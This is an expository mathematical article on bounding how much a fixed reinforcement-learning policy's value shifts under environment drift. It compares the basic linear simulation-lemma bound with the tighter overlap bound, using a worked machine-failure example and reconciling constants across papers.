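# How far a fixed reinforcement-learning policy's value can shift when its environment drifts

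## Fixed policies in changing environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. An operator may then run that policy unchanged for months while its environment changes, as when parts wear, traffic shifts, or customers change their habits. The reward the policy collects then rises or falls. How much the reward can change depends on how much the environment has changed, and this relationship has a fairly exact mathematical form.

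### Policies and their value

The usual model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), and a reward r(s,a) for each step, here always between 0 and 1. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Under a *fixed* policy, the choice of action can still depend on the state, but these probabilities stay the same while the environment changes.

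The value of a policy from a given start is the total reward it earns on average. That total can be kept finite by stopping after H steps, the horizon, or by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If rewards are at most 1, discounted values cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). This number, the effective horizon, is also roughly how many steps matter. More precisely, Kearns and Singh (2002) showed in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that ignoring everything after (1/(1−γ))·log(1/(ε(1−γ))) steps lowers the value by no more than ε. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and 461 steps capture all but at most one unit of a value that could be as high as 100.

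A very small example will serve throughout. A machine is either working or permanently failed. A working machine earns 1 per step and then fails with probability q before the next step; a failed machine earns 0 for ever. The operator's fixed policy is to run it at normal speed. A working machine collects 1 now and, if it survives, faces the same prospect again one step later, so its discounted value V satisfies

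V = 1 + γ(1−q)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1−q)).

Over a finite horizon of H steps, the value is 1 + (1−q) + … + (1−q)^(H−1), or (1 − (1−q)^H)/q. In this example, drift raises q. With γ = 0.99, a rise in q from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the value from 50.25 to 33.56. Over 100 undiscounted steps, the same rise lowers it from 63.40 to 43.37. In both cases, one extra percentage point of failure risk lowers the value by about a third because the machine faces that risk at every step.

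The example closely resembles one that Lobel and Parr (2024) built for a different purpose in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They also point out that a higher failure probability works like a heavier discount. A discount factor of γ is equivalent to a probability 1−γ of entering, at each step, a state with no reward and no exit, and failure leads to the same kind of state.

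### Measuring how far an environment has moved

Total variation (TV) distance measures the change in transition probabilities. *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) defines it as half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and later 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the L1 distance is 0.4 and the TV distance is 0.2. The overlap between the two distributions is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, which always equals one minus the TV distance. The probability of any event, whether it includes one outcome or several, has changed by at most 0.2.

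For the machine, the next-step probabilities of working and failed go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.98, 0.02). The L1 distance between these distributions is 0.02, and the TV distance is 0.01, which equals the rise in q. The transition mismatch δ_P between two environments is the largest TV distance over all states and actions. Here it is 0.01, because a failed machine behaves the same way in both environments. Some papers use L1 and others use TV, and a reader who confuses them will be off by a factor of two.

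A cruder alternative is to record only the largest change in any single transition probability. Many small changes can add up, so a guarantee based on this measure has to account for the number of states. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, give an example in which, for one state and action, all the probability moves from one successor state to another. The L1 distance is 2. An older bound used the largest single change, which is 1, multiplied by the number of states, which gives 100 in an environment with 100 states.

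TV ignores how different the states are from one another. Moving probability from "working" to "slightly worn" counts exactly as much as moving the same amount from "working" to "broken". For this reason, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the states are. Unlike TV, it requires a sensible distance between states to be defined first.

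The effect of a change in probabilities on value is limited by the span, the largest minus the smallest value of a function over the states. If two distributions lie at TV distance d, the function's averages under them differ by at most d times its span. Müller, in *How Does the Solution of a Markov Decision Process Depend*, identifies the span as the factor that belongs with TV, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the same bound as half the range times the L1 distance. At q = 0.01, the machine's value function is 50.25 in the working state and 0 in the failed state, so its span is 50.25. Its average over the next state is 49.75 under the old probabilities and 49.25 under the new ones, a gap of 0.50, which is 0.01 × 50.25. Adding 1,000 to both values would not change the gap, because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

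The reward mismatch δ_r is simply the largest absolute difference between the two reward functions. If wear cuts the working machine's output from 1 to 0.9 per step, δ_r is 0.1, and at q = 0.01 the value drops from 50.25 to 45.23. Values from sources that use another reward scale are easy to convert. University of Washington's *Statistical Reinforcement Learning Homework 1* (2026) includes an exercise to show that adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every optimal value, and that multiplying rewards by a positive factor multiplies those values by the same factor. Both facts also hold for any fixed policy. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's rewards run from −1 to 1, so differences in value are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1.

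### Three comparisons under one drift

When the environment changes during a run as well as between runs, "the value of the policy has changed" can mean several things. Lecarpentier and Rachelson model such an environment with transition probabilities P_t and rewards r_t that depend on the date t. Their *snapshot* at date t is the stationary MDP that results from freezing P_t and r_t for ever. The live process uses P_t for the step at date t, P_(t+1) for the next one, and so on. A policy that starts at date t therefore has a value in the snapshot and a value in the live process, and the two are generally equal only if the environment stops changing.

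Let the machine's failure probability be 0.01 during steps 0 to 49, 0.02 during steps 50 to 99, and 0.03 from step 100 onwards. The discount factor is 0.99, and the machine is working at whichever step the count begins.

| Comparison | First value | Second value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at step 0 and snapshot at step 50 | 50.25 | 33.56 | 16.69 |
| Snapshot at step 0 and live process from step 0 | 50.25 | 43.47 | 6.79 |
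| Live process from step 0 and live process from step 50 | 43.47 | 31.71 | 11.75 |

The policy and the drift are the same in every row, yet the differences run from under 7 to almost 17.

An engineer who builds one simulator from January's data and another from June's, then runs the old policy in both, is comparing snapshots of the environment. Much of the theory makes the same kind of comparison. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026), for instance, relates changes in a sequence of value functions to changes in rewards and transition matrices, where each value function is defined for the environment at one moment.

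The gap between a policy's value in a snapshot and its value in the live process is a forecasting error. In the example, someone measures the environment today, computes that the policy is worth 50.25, and deploys it, but the environment then changes. The error is smaller than the gap between the snapshot values because the first fifty steps, which carry most of the discounted weight, match the forecast.

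A policy's value in the live process can change substantially between two dates even when the snapshots at those dates are identical. The snapshots at steps 0 and 49 are the same because q is 0.01 at both, but the live value falls from 43.47 to 32.08. It falls because the rise in failure risk is fifty steps away at step 0 and only one step away at step 49. An operator who inspected the machine at both dates could find no difference, even though its expected future output had dropped by about a quarter.

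### One policy in two environments

Two results with confusingly similar proofs dominate this area, and only one of them is about drift.

The performance difference lemma compares two policies in one environment. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it while looking for a training method that would improve a policy at every update. It relies on the *advantage* A^π(s,a): the value of taking action a once in state s and following π from then on, minus the value of following π from the start. The lemma equates the difference between the two policies' values with the advantages that the new policy π′ collects along its own path:

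V^π′(s) − V^π(s) = the expected sum of γᵗ A^π(s_t, a_t) when π′ chooses the actions, starting from s.

The proof adds and subtracts V^π at every state along that path, so all of these terms except the first cancel in pairs.

Suppose the machine also has a slow setting, which earns 0.9 per step and fails with probability 0.005. If the failure probability at normal speed is q = 0.01, one slow step followed by normal running is worth 50.40, an advantage of about 0.149 over normal running throughout. A machine that always runs slowly works for 66.9 discounted steps on average. Multiplying this by the advantage gives 9.95, the difference between the slow policy's value of 60.20 and the normal policy's 50.25.

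If π′ and π are the same policy, both sides of the formula are zero, because a policy's average advantage over itself is zero. The lemma therefore cannot measure the effect of drift, in which the transition probabilities change while the policy stays fixed. It can still help determine whether a new policy would do better in the changed environment.

The simulation lemma, from the same 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh that made the effective horizon precise, compares one policy's value in two environments. Their algorithm explores an unknown MDP, builds an estimated model of the states it has visited often enough, and plans inside that model, so they needed to know that a policy's return in the model would be close to its return in reality. The lemma guarantees that the two values agree to within ε if every reward and transition probability in the model is within α of its true value, for α of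 the order of (ε/(NTG))². Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter, and G is the largest possible return over those steps. In the proof, they set aside the paths that cross very improbable transitions. On the remaining paths, a small absolute error in each probability is also a small percentage error, which compounds over T steps.

Kearns and Singh needed only a crude condition to get an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, but that condition is far too strict to be useful for measuring drift. With two states, T = 461, G of about 100 and ε = 1, the expression comes to roughly 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the machine's failure probability has to move by about 0.0004 before its value changes by one unit. Later versions give much tighter bounds by using L1 or TV distance instead of the entry-by-entry condition. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents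 the lemma as an exact identity for the difference between the two values. The name also varies, and the lecture notes *Approximate Planning* call the one-policy, two-environment result "Version II" of the performance difference lemma.

The question predates both lemmas. Müller credits Whitt (1978, 1979) and Hinderer (1979) with bounds that use the total variation distance between transition probabilities, and extends the approach to a family of distances that includes total variation. Csáji and Monostori later applied bounds of this kind to environments that change over time. These results compare *optimal* values, so the policy may differ between the two environments. A fixed policy is a special case, because when the policy's choices are the only ones allowed, the optimal value is the policy's own value.

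The simulation lemma requires a bound on how much two environments differ, but the difference can come from wear and tear as well as from estimation error. They can therefore be the same factory in March and in June, and neither has to be a model.

Suppose two environments share their states and actions, their transitions differ by at most δ_P in total variation, and their rewards differ by at most δ_r. We want to bound the difference between the values of one unchanged policy π in the two environments, measured from the starting state where they differ most. Both values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so they differ by at most 1/(1−γ), or by at most H over a finite horizon of H steps. For the machine this limit is 100, and any other bound is informative only if it is smaller.

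## The value-difference identity and the basic bound

The difference between the two values has an exact formula. Replacing each term in the formula with its largest possible size gives the bound.

### Subtracting one value from the other

We call the two environments old and new. P_t, r_t and V_t are the transition probabilities, the rewards and the policy's value in the old environment, and P̂_t, r̂_t and V̂_t are their counterparts in the new one. The subscript t allows either environment to change from step to step, though it may also stay fixed. A run has H steps, numbered 0 to H−1, and V_t(s) is the expected total reward from step t to the end for a run that is in state s at step t. No reward is earned after the last step, so V_H and V̂_H are zero.

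A policy's value obeys the Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward of the present step and the average value one step later:

V_t(s) = E_{a∼π}[ r_t(s,a) + (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a) ].

Here (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a) is the sum of P_t(s′|s,a)·V_{t+1}(s′) over all next states s′. The new environment has the same equation with hats on everything except π, because the policy has not changed. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves a reward difference, r_t − r̂_t, and a transition part, P_t V_{t+1} − P̂_t V̂_{t+1}, in which the probabilities and the values both differ. Adding and subtracting P_t V̂_{t+1} separates the two:

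P_t V_{t+1} − P̂_t V̂_{t+1} = P_t (V_{t+1} − V̂_{t+1}) + (P_t − P̂_t) V̂_{t+1}.

The term with P_t − P̂_t compares two averages of a single function, V̂_{t+1}. The other term is the original value difference again, one step later, averaged over where the old environment leads. The same subtraction applies to it, and then to what it leaves, until step H, where both values are zero. The result is

V_0(s) − V̂_0(s) = E_old[ Σ_t (r_t − r̂_t)(s_t,a_t) + ((P_t − P̂_t) V̂_{t+1})(s_t,a_t) ],

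where t runs from 0 to H−1 and E_old averages over runs of π in the old environment. With discounting, step t gets the weight γᵗ and V̂_{t+1} gets one further factor of γ. The part left over after n steps is then at most γⁿ/(1−γ), which shrinks to zero.

The identity is exact, so it holds however large the drift is. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* presents it for runs of fixed length whose transitions and rewards may depend on the step. The identity covers both this step-dependence and drift. The two differ, as Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation*, because an environment can have different transitions at step 3 and step 4 and still repeat the same sequence in every run.

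We can check the identity on the machine example, with γ = 0.99 and a failure probability that rises from 0.01 to 0.02. In the old environment, the machine works for 50.25 discounted steps on average. At each of these steps, the new environment moves 0.01 of probability from a state with value 33.56 to a state with value zero, which is a loss of 0.332 after one step of discounting. Multiplying 0.332 by 50.25 gives 16.69, which is the difference between the two snapshot values.

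The difference V_0 − V̂_0 also equals the average, over runs in the *new* environment, of the same sum with V_{t+1} in place of V̂_{t+1}. This version is often more convenient after deployment, because an operator may already have the old value function from training and can observe which states the policy visits now.

The identity also works for an environment that changes during the run. In the earlier machine example, the snapshot value at step 0 exceeded the value in the live process by 6.79. The live failure probability equals the snapshot's for the first fifty steps, so those steps contribute nothing to the difference. It is 0.01 higher during steps 50 to 99, which contribute about 4.8, and 0.02 higher from step 100 on, which adds about 2.0 in total.

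### The same cancellation in the performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma, which compares two policies in one environment, rests on the same argument. Take any functions f_0, …, f_H of the state, with f_H = 0, and follow a run through the states s_0, s_1, and so on. The sum of f_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − f_t(s_t) over all steps collapses to −f_0(s_0), because the intermediate terms cancel in pairs. Adding the rewards and averaging over runs gives

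V_0(s) − f_0(s) = E[ Σ_t r_t(s_t,a_t) + f_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − f_t(s_t) ].

The function f can be read as a guess at the value, and each term of the sum is the guess's one-step error. If f is the same policy's value in another environment, the average error at each step is the reward difference plus the transition difference applied to f, which gives the identity above. If f is another policy's value in the same environment, the average error is the advantage, which gives the performance difference lemma.

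The cancellation still holds when transitions, rewards and discount factors all vary with time. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) extends the performance difference lemma to this setting. Some discount factors may exceed 1, provided that the accumulated discount weights stay bounded and tend to zero over time.

The sum contains errors from both the policy and the environment when both change, but only the environment's error when the policy is fixed. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) bounds the value difference in the general case, where models, rewards and policies all differ. Suppose the machine's operator switches to the slow setting, which earns 0.9 per step, just as wear doubles that setting's failure probability from 0.005 to 0.01. Measured against the old value of 50.25, each working step gains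 0.149 from the policy change and loses 0.249 from the environment change. The net loss of 0.1 per step over 50.25 discounted steps is 5.03, which brings the machine's value down to 45.23.

### Bounding each term

A reward term is at most δ_r in size, so H of them add up to at most Hδ_r. A transition term is the difference between two averages of V̂_{t+1}, under distributions no more than δ_P apart in total variation, so it is at most δ_P times the span of V̂_{t+1}. After step t, H−1−t steps remain, and each pays between 0 and 1. The span is therefore at most H−1−t. The sum H−1 + H−2 + … + 0 equals H(H−1)/2, and so

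|V_0(s) − V̂_0(s)| ≤ Hδ_r + δ_P·H(H−1)/2.

With discounting, the span of the future value is at most 1/(1−γ) at every step. The weights on the transition terms, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1−γ). This gives

|V_0(s) − V̂_0(s)| ≤ δ_r/(1−γ) + γδ_P/(1−γ)².

If the environments vary with time, δ_r and δ_P are the largest mismatches at any step. Both bounds hold for every starting state and every fixed policy.

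A shorter proof of the discounted bound doesn't need the full identity. Let D be the largest difference between the two values over all starting states. Applying the subtraction once gives D ≤ δ_r + γδ_P/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the same bound. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) uses a recursion of this kind. Unlike the identity, this proof doesn't track which states the policy visits, and sharper bounds need that information.

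### Why transitions cost an extra factor of the horizon

An error in the reward affects only what is earned at that step. If a machine earns 0.99 instead of 1 today, tomorrow's output is unaffected. But an error in the transition can put the machine in a worse state and reduce everything it earns from then on. The bound therefore multiplies the reward mismatch by the number of steps, and the transition mismatch by both the number of steps and the value still to come.

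Over 100 undiscounted steps, a reward mismatch of 0.01 changes the value by at most 1, and a transition mismatch of 0.01 changes it by at most 49.5. Over 200 steps, the limits are 2 and 199. Doubling the horizon doubles the reward limit but roughly quadruples the transition limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition mismatch adds 99 times as much to the bound as a reward mismatch of the same size.

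The span of future value multiplies δ_P, and the horizon only limits how large that span can be. Csáji and Monostori mention an extreme case, an environment in which every action has zero cost. Its value is zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so changing them has no effect, but changing the costs does.

The same structure appears without a fixed horizon or a discount. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) studies tasks that end when the system reaches a goal, with costs between 0 and 1 per step. It bounds the change in the optimal cost between two episodes by T(Δ_c + BΔ_P). T is the largest expected number of steps to the goal from the usual start under any episode's optimal policy. B, the value at stake after a wrong transition, is the largest expected cost to the goal from any state. Δ_c and Δ_P are the total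 changes in costs and in transitions over all episodes, with transitions measured in L1. If the goal is many steps away but each step has a low cost, B is much smaller than T, so the transition term TBΔ_P is much smaller than T²Δ_P.

### A machine that begins to fail

Suppose the machine never failed in the old environment and now fails with probability 0.01 after each step. Over 100 steps its value drops from 100 to 63.4, a loss of 36.6. The rewards have not changed and δ_P is 0.01, so the bound on the loss is 0.01 × 4,950 = 49.5.

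The version of the identity that follows the new environment shows where the extra 12.9 comes from. In the old environment, a working machine earns 1 at every remaining step, so a failure right after step t loses exactly 99−t. The loss due to step t is therefore 0.01(99−t) times the probability that the machine is still working at step t in the new environment.

| Step | Steps still to come | Probability of still working | Actual loss | Allowance in the bound |
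|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 75 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 74 | 25 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 100 steps | | | 36.6 | 49.5 |

The bound assumes the full mismatch at every step, but the two environments behave identically once the machine has failed, because it cannot fail again. By the last step, the machine is in the failed state with probability 0.63.

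With γ = 0.99 and no fixed horizon, the same change lowers the value from 100 to 50.25, a loss of 49.75. The bound on this loss is 99, just below the limit of 100 that holds for any two environments.

### Csáji and Monostori's bounds

Csáji and Monostori (2008) bound changes in the *optimal* value, using costs in place of rewards. Let C be the largest absolute cost and n the number of states. If only the transitions change, an earlier bound, which they credit to Kalmár and colleagues (1998), limits the change in the optimal value to nγC/(1−γ)² times the largest change in any single transition probability. Csáji and Monostori's own theorem replaces n times the largest single change with the largest L1 distance, giving γC/(1−γ)² times that distance. If only the costs change, the optimal value changes by at most the largest cost difference divided by 1−γ, which matches the reward part of the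 basic bound.

Removing n matters because the number of states depends partly on how we model the environment. Adding 98 states to the model that the two-state machine never enters multiplies the older bound by fifty but leaves the L1 distance unchanged.

The proof for optimal values needs one extra step, because the best action in a state may differ between the two environments. In each state, Csáji and Monostori pick the action that is optimal in whichever environment has the lower optimal cost there. That action costs at least as much as the optimum in the other environment, so the difference between its costs in the two environments is at least as large as the difference between the optimal costs. They then add and subtract a mixed term, as above. Chen and Luo get the same result from the lemma that allows both policy and environment to change. For optimal policies, the sign of the policy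 part lets them drop it from an upper bound.

The extra step is unnecessary for a fixed policy because its action probabilities are the same in both environments. Csáji and Monostori remark that all their estimates hold for any stationary policy, including randomized ones, and refer to Csáji's doctoral thesis for the proof. The derivation above gives a direct argument for changes in transitions and rewards.

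They also consider a planner that computes optimal values in an inaccurate model and then acts greedily on them in the real environment. Compared with acting optimally, the planner loses at most 2γ/(1−γ) times their bound on the change in optimal value, a multiplier of 198 at γ = 0.99. This loss is different from the change in a fixed policy's value, since a policy can lose half its value and still be the best one available.

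A fixed policy's value is Lipschitz continuous in the transitions and costs, so the change in value never exceeds a fixed multiple of the change in the environment. No such multiple exists for changes in the discount factor. If it changes from γ₁ to γ₂, the bound on the change in value is C·|γ₁−γ₂| / ((1−γ₁)(1−γ₂)), which grows without limit as either factor approaches 1. For example, suppose there is one state and one action, which costs 1 at every step. The value is 1 when γ = 0 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1, although γ has changed by less than 1. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the value from 100 to 200. The value is Lipschitz continuous in the discount factor if all the discount factors stay below some fixed number smaller than 1.

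The fixed discount matters for the machine, whose failure probability q acts like extra discounting. With γ fixed at 0.99, the basic bound limits the change in value to 9,900 times the change in q. Without a discount, a machine that runs until it fails is worth 1/q, and no fixed multiple of the change in q bounds the change in value when q can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Reconciling the constants

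Recent papers state the transition part of the bound with coefficients that differ by factors of two or four. Some of the variation comes from the choice between L1 and TV distance. The rest comes from whether a proof multiplies the L1 distance by the largest absolute value of the value function or by half its span (its maximum minus its minimum). For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest absolute value can be as high as 1/(1−γ), but half the span is at most 1/(2(1−γ)), so using the span halves the bound. For rewards between −1 and 1, values can range from −1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ), so both methods give a factor of 1/(1−γ).

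Csáji and Monostori use the largest absolute cost, so their transition bound is twice the basic one when costs lie between 0 and 1, and equals the corresponding span bound when costs lie between −1 and 1.

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) considers policies that must stay fixed after training because the data are unavailable, retraining is expensive, or any change would need fresh approval. Most of the paper concerns changed goals, but one theorem covers changed transitions. If the training and deployment environments differ by at most ε_P in TV distance, any policy's return differs between them by at most 2γR_max·ε_P/(1−γ)², where R_max bounds the size of the rewards.

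Their proof tracks the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state, rather than future value. They show that this distribution moves by at most 2γε_P/(1−γ) in L1 distance, then multiply by R_max/(1−γ) to bound the change in value. For the machine, raising the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the working share from 0.503 to 0.336, an L1 change of 0.334. Multiplying by 100 gives 33.4, exactly twice the true loss of 16.69. L1 distance counts the shifted probability twice, once as a decrease in the working state and once as an increase in the failed state, but only the decrease reduces reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, using TV distance instead of L1 in the multiplication removes the factor of two.

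*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a bound with the sharper constant, ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P·V_max/(2(1−γ)), where ε_R is the reward mismatch, ε_P is an L1 distance and V_max = R_max/(1−γ). With R_max = 1 and ε_P = 2δ_P, this is the basic bound. The 2 in the denominator requires rewards between 0 and R_max, and must be removed if rewards can also be negative.

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) compares a policy's value in a simulator and in reality, averaging over states instead of taking the worst state. Its recursion uses the L1 distance without the factor of one half, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the coefficient is again twice that of the basic bound. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* has the coefficient 2γR_max/(1−γ)² and credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh.

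Finite-horizon bounds usually differ because they count the remaining steps less carefully. *Dynamic Treatment on Networks* (2026) gives Hε_r + H²ε_P for rewards between 0 and 1, using TV distance. The H² comes from allowing a future value of H at every step, even near the end of the run, and is slightly more than twice H(H−1)/2. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the change in optimal values by H²ε₀. It calls ε₀ a total variation bound, but its formula sums the absolute differences without halving them, so the bound is 2H²δ_P in the units used here.

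The table converts the transition terms of the bounds to TV distance, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last column evaluates these terms at a mismatch of 0.01, with γ = 0.99 or H = 100.

| Source | Distance in the source | Transition part after conversion | Mismatch of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bound, discounted | TV | γδ_P/(1−γ)² | 99 |
| *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* | L1 | γδ_P/(1−γ)² | 99 |
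| Csáji and Monostori | L1 | 2γδ_P/(1−γ)² | 198 |
| Hossain and colleagues | TV | 2γδ_P/(1−γ)² | 198 |
| *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* | L1, averaged over states | 2γδ_P/(1−γ)² | 198 |
| Basic bound, finite horizon | TV | δ_P·H(H−1)/2 | 49.5 |
| *Dynamic Treatment on Networks* | TV | H²δ_P | 100 |
| *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* | L1 | 2H²δ_P | 200 |

All of these bounds are valid, and the constant rarely matters in a proof about growth rates. It does matter in numerical calculations, because a bound of 100 or more is uninformative in either setting. Over 100 steps, the bound that carefully counts the remaining steps limits the loss to about half the machine's output, while H²δ_P does not rule out losing all of it.

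## When the basic bound is tight and when it is vacuous

The basic bound is vacuous when it exceeds the largest possible difference between two values, because it is then still true but rules nothing out. With γ = 0.99, for example, two values can differ by at most 100, but a transition mismatch of 0.02 gives a bound of 198. The bound exceeds this limit once δ_P exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 here. Over a horizon of H steps, the limit is H, and the bound exceeds it once δ_P exceeds 2/(H−1), or about 0.0202 for H = 100.

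### Misplacing more probability than there is

The fault is easiest to see in the distribution over states. When the same policy starts from the same state in both environments, Lobel and Parr show that the usual way of adding up errors lets the two state distributions move apart by another δ_P at every step, so it bounds their TV distance after t steps only by tδ_P. The expected rewards at step t then differ by at most tδ_P. The discounted sum of these limits, δ_P(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), equals γδ_P/(1−γ)², which is the transition part of the basic bound.

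The term tδ_P can exceed 1, the largest possible TV distance. With δ_P = 0.02, it reaches 1 at step 50 and 2 at step 100, so at step 100 the sum uses a value twice the maximum.

Capping each tδ_P at 1 lowers the bound from 198 to 78.2 for δ_P = 0.02, and from 99 to 62.8 for δ_P = 0.01. Both capped bounds are still too high, because a mismatch can only separate probability mass that the two distributions still share, and that shared mass shrinks at every step. After 50 steps with δ_P = 0.02, the distributions may share as little as 36% of their mass. The next step can then separate only 2% of that 36%, or about 0.7% of the total.

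### The overlap argument

Lobel and Parr therefore track the overlap of the two distributions instead of their distance. Let m_t(s) be the smaller of the two probabilities of being in state s after t steps. Both environments have at least this much probability in s, and from there both send at least the smaller of their two transition probabilities to each next state s′. Hence

m_{t+1}(s′) ≥ Σ_s m_t(s) · min(P^π(s′|s), P̂^π(s′|s)),

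where P^π and P̂^π are the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's choice of action. For any state s, the minimums add up over s′ to the overlap of the two next-state distributions, which is at least 1−δ_P. Each step therefore keeps at least a share 1−δ_P of the overlap that was left. Both runs begin in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1 and is at least (1−δ_P)^t after t steps. (The last line of the published proof has a maximum over states where the argument needs a minimum, but the result is correct.)

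The same fact can be described in terms of single runs. A coupling draws two random outcomes jointly while each keeps its own distribution. Any two distributions have a maximal coupling, in which the two outcomes differ with probability exactly equal to the TV distance (*MINT*, 2026). Two runs of the policy, one in each environment, can therefore be drawn so that, whenever they are in the same state, they take the same step with probability at least 1−δ_P. They are still together after t steps with probability at least (1−δ_P)^t.

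To turn overlap into value, suppose the old environment is the better one. On the shared probability, the rewards at step t differ by at most δ_r. On the rest, the old environment pays at most 1 and the new one at least 0. If the total overlap is m, the expected rewards differ by at most (1−m) + mδ_r, or 1 − (1−δ_r)m. This is largest when m is smallest, so (1−δ_P)^t can take its place. Summing over all steps with discounting gives

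|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−δ_r)/(1 − γ(1−δ_P)).

Lobel and Parr state this with an L1 distance ε_T, which equals 2δ_P. Without discounting, the corresponding bound over H steps is

|V_0 − V̂_0| ≤ H − (1−δ_r)·(1 − (1−δ_P)^H)/δ_P.

Neither bound can exceed the largest possible value, because the overlap never falls below zero.

The difference also matters when the only reward comes at the end. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) built a simulated test of an AI agent that directs two workers in Cairo who assemble desk lamps, and the score is the number of lamps delivered. They bound the gap between an agent's expected scores in the simulator and in the real city by the highest possible score times the sum of the simulator's expected one-step errors, each measured in TV. Their proof couples the simulated and real runs. Because the score is given only at the end, runs that diverge can differ by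 at most the highest possible score, so the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, not quadratically. An error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps would still make this bound vacuous, while the product form, 1 − 0.99^100, would limit the gap to 63% of the highest score. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors or derive a numerical guarantee from the bound.

### A machine that attains the bound

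The overlap bound is tight, meaning that some pair of environments reaches it exactly. Lobel and Parr's pair amounts to the machine before and after it begins to fail. The machine initially earns 1 per step and never fails, but after the change it earns 1−δ_r per step and fails with probability δ_P after each step.

Drift lowers the machine's value from 1/(1−γ) to (1−δ_r)/(1−γ(1−δ_P)), and this loss exactly equals the overlap bound. The loss of 49.75 at γ = 0.99 and δ_P = 0.01 is therefore the largest possible for that mismatch. If wear also cuts output from 1 to 0.9 per step, the loss is 54.77, which again equals the bound. Without that cut, the loss over 100 undiscounted steps is 36.6, which equals the finite-horizon bound.

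The second term of the bound is the value of receiving a reward of 1−δ_r at every step under a discount factor of γ(1−δ_P), so in the worst case a transition mismatch acts as extra discounting. A transition mismatch of δ_P = 0.01 reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.9801 and shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

The same mismatch matters more when the original horizon is longer. At γ = 0.9, it shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 9.2, and the policy can lose at most 8% of the largest possible value. At γ = 0.999, it shortens the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to 91, and the policy can lose up to 91%. The basic bound at γ = 0.999 is 9,990, about ten times the largest possible value.

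### The linear bound as a first-order approximation

The two bounds are related by a simple factor. Let x be the transition part of the basic bound as a fraction of the largest possible value, so x = γδ_P/(1−γ). Some algebra shows that

overlap bound = basic bound / (1 + x).

For δ_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, x is 0.99, so dividing the basic bound of 99 by 1 + x gives 49.75. A reader can correct a published basic bound the same way, without repeating the proof, once its constants follow the same convention. When only the transitions drift, the basic bound becomes vacuous at x = 1, where the overlap bound is half the largest possible value.

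| Transition mismatch δ_P | Basic bound | Overlap bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 9.01 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

All rows use γ = 0.99 and δ_r = 0, and the largest possible value is 100.

When the mismatches are small, 1 + x is close to 1 and the bounds nearly agree. Lobel and Parr show that the basic bound is the first-order Taylor expansion of theirs around δ_P = δ_r = 0. No bound that is linear in the two mismatches can have smaller coefficients than the basic bound and still hold for every pair of environments.

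The overlap bound therefore helps mainly to rule out near-total loss after a large change, and it offers little to an operator who can tolerate only small losses. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100, the mismatch must be below 0.00101 under the basic bound and below 0.00112 under the overlap bound. To guarantee a loss of at most 90, the limits are 0.0091 and 0.091, a tenfold difference.

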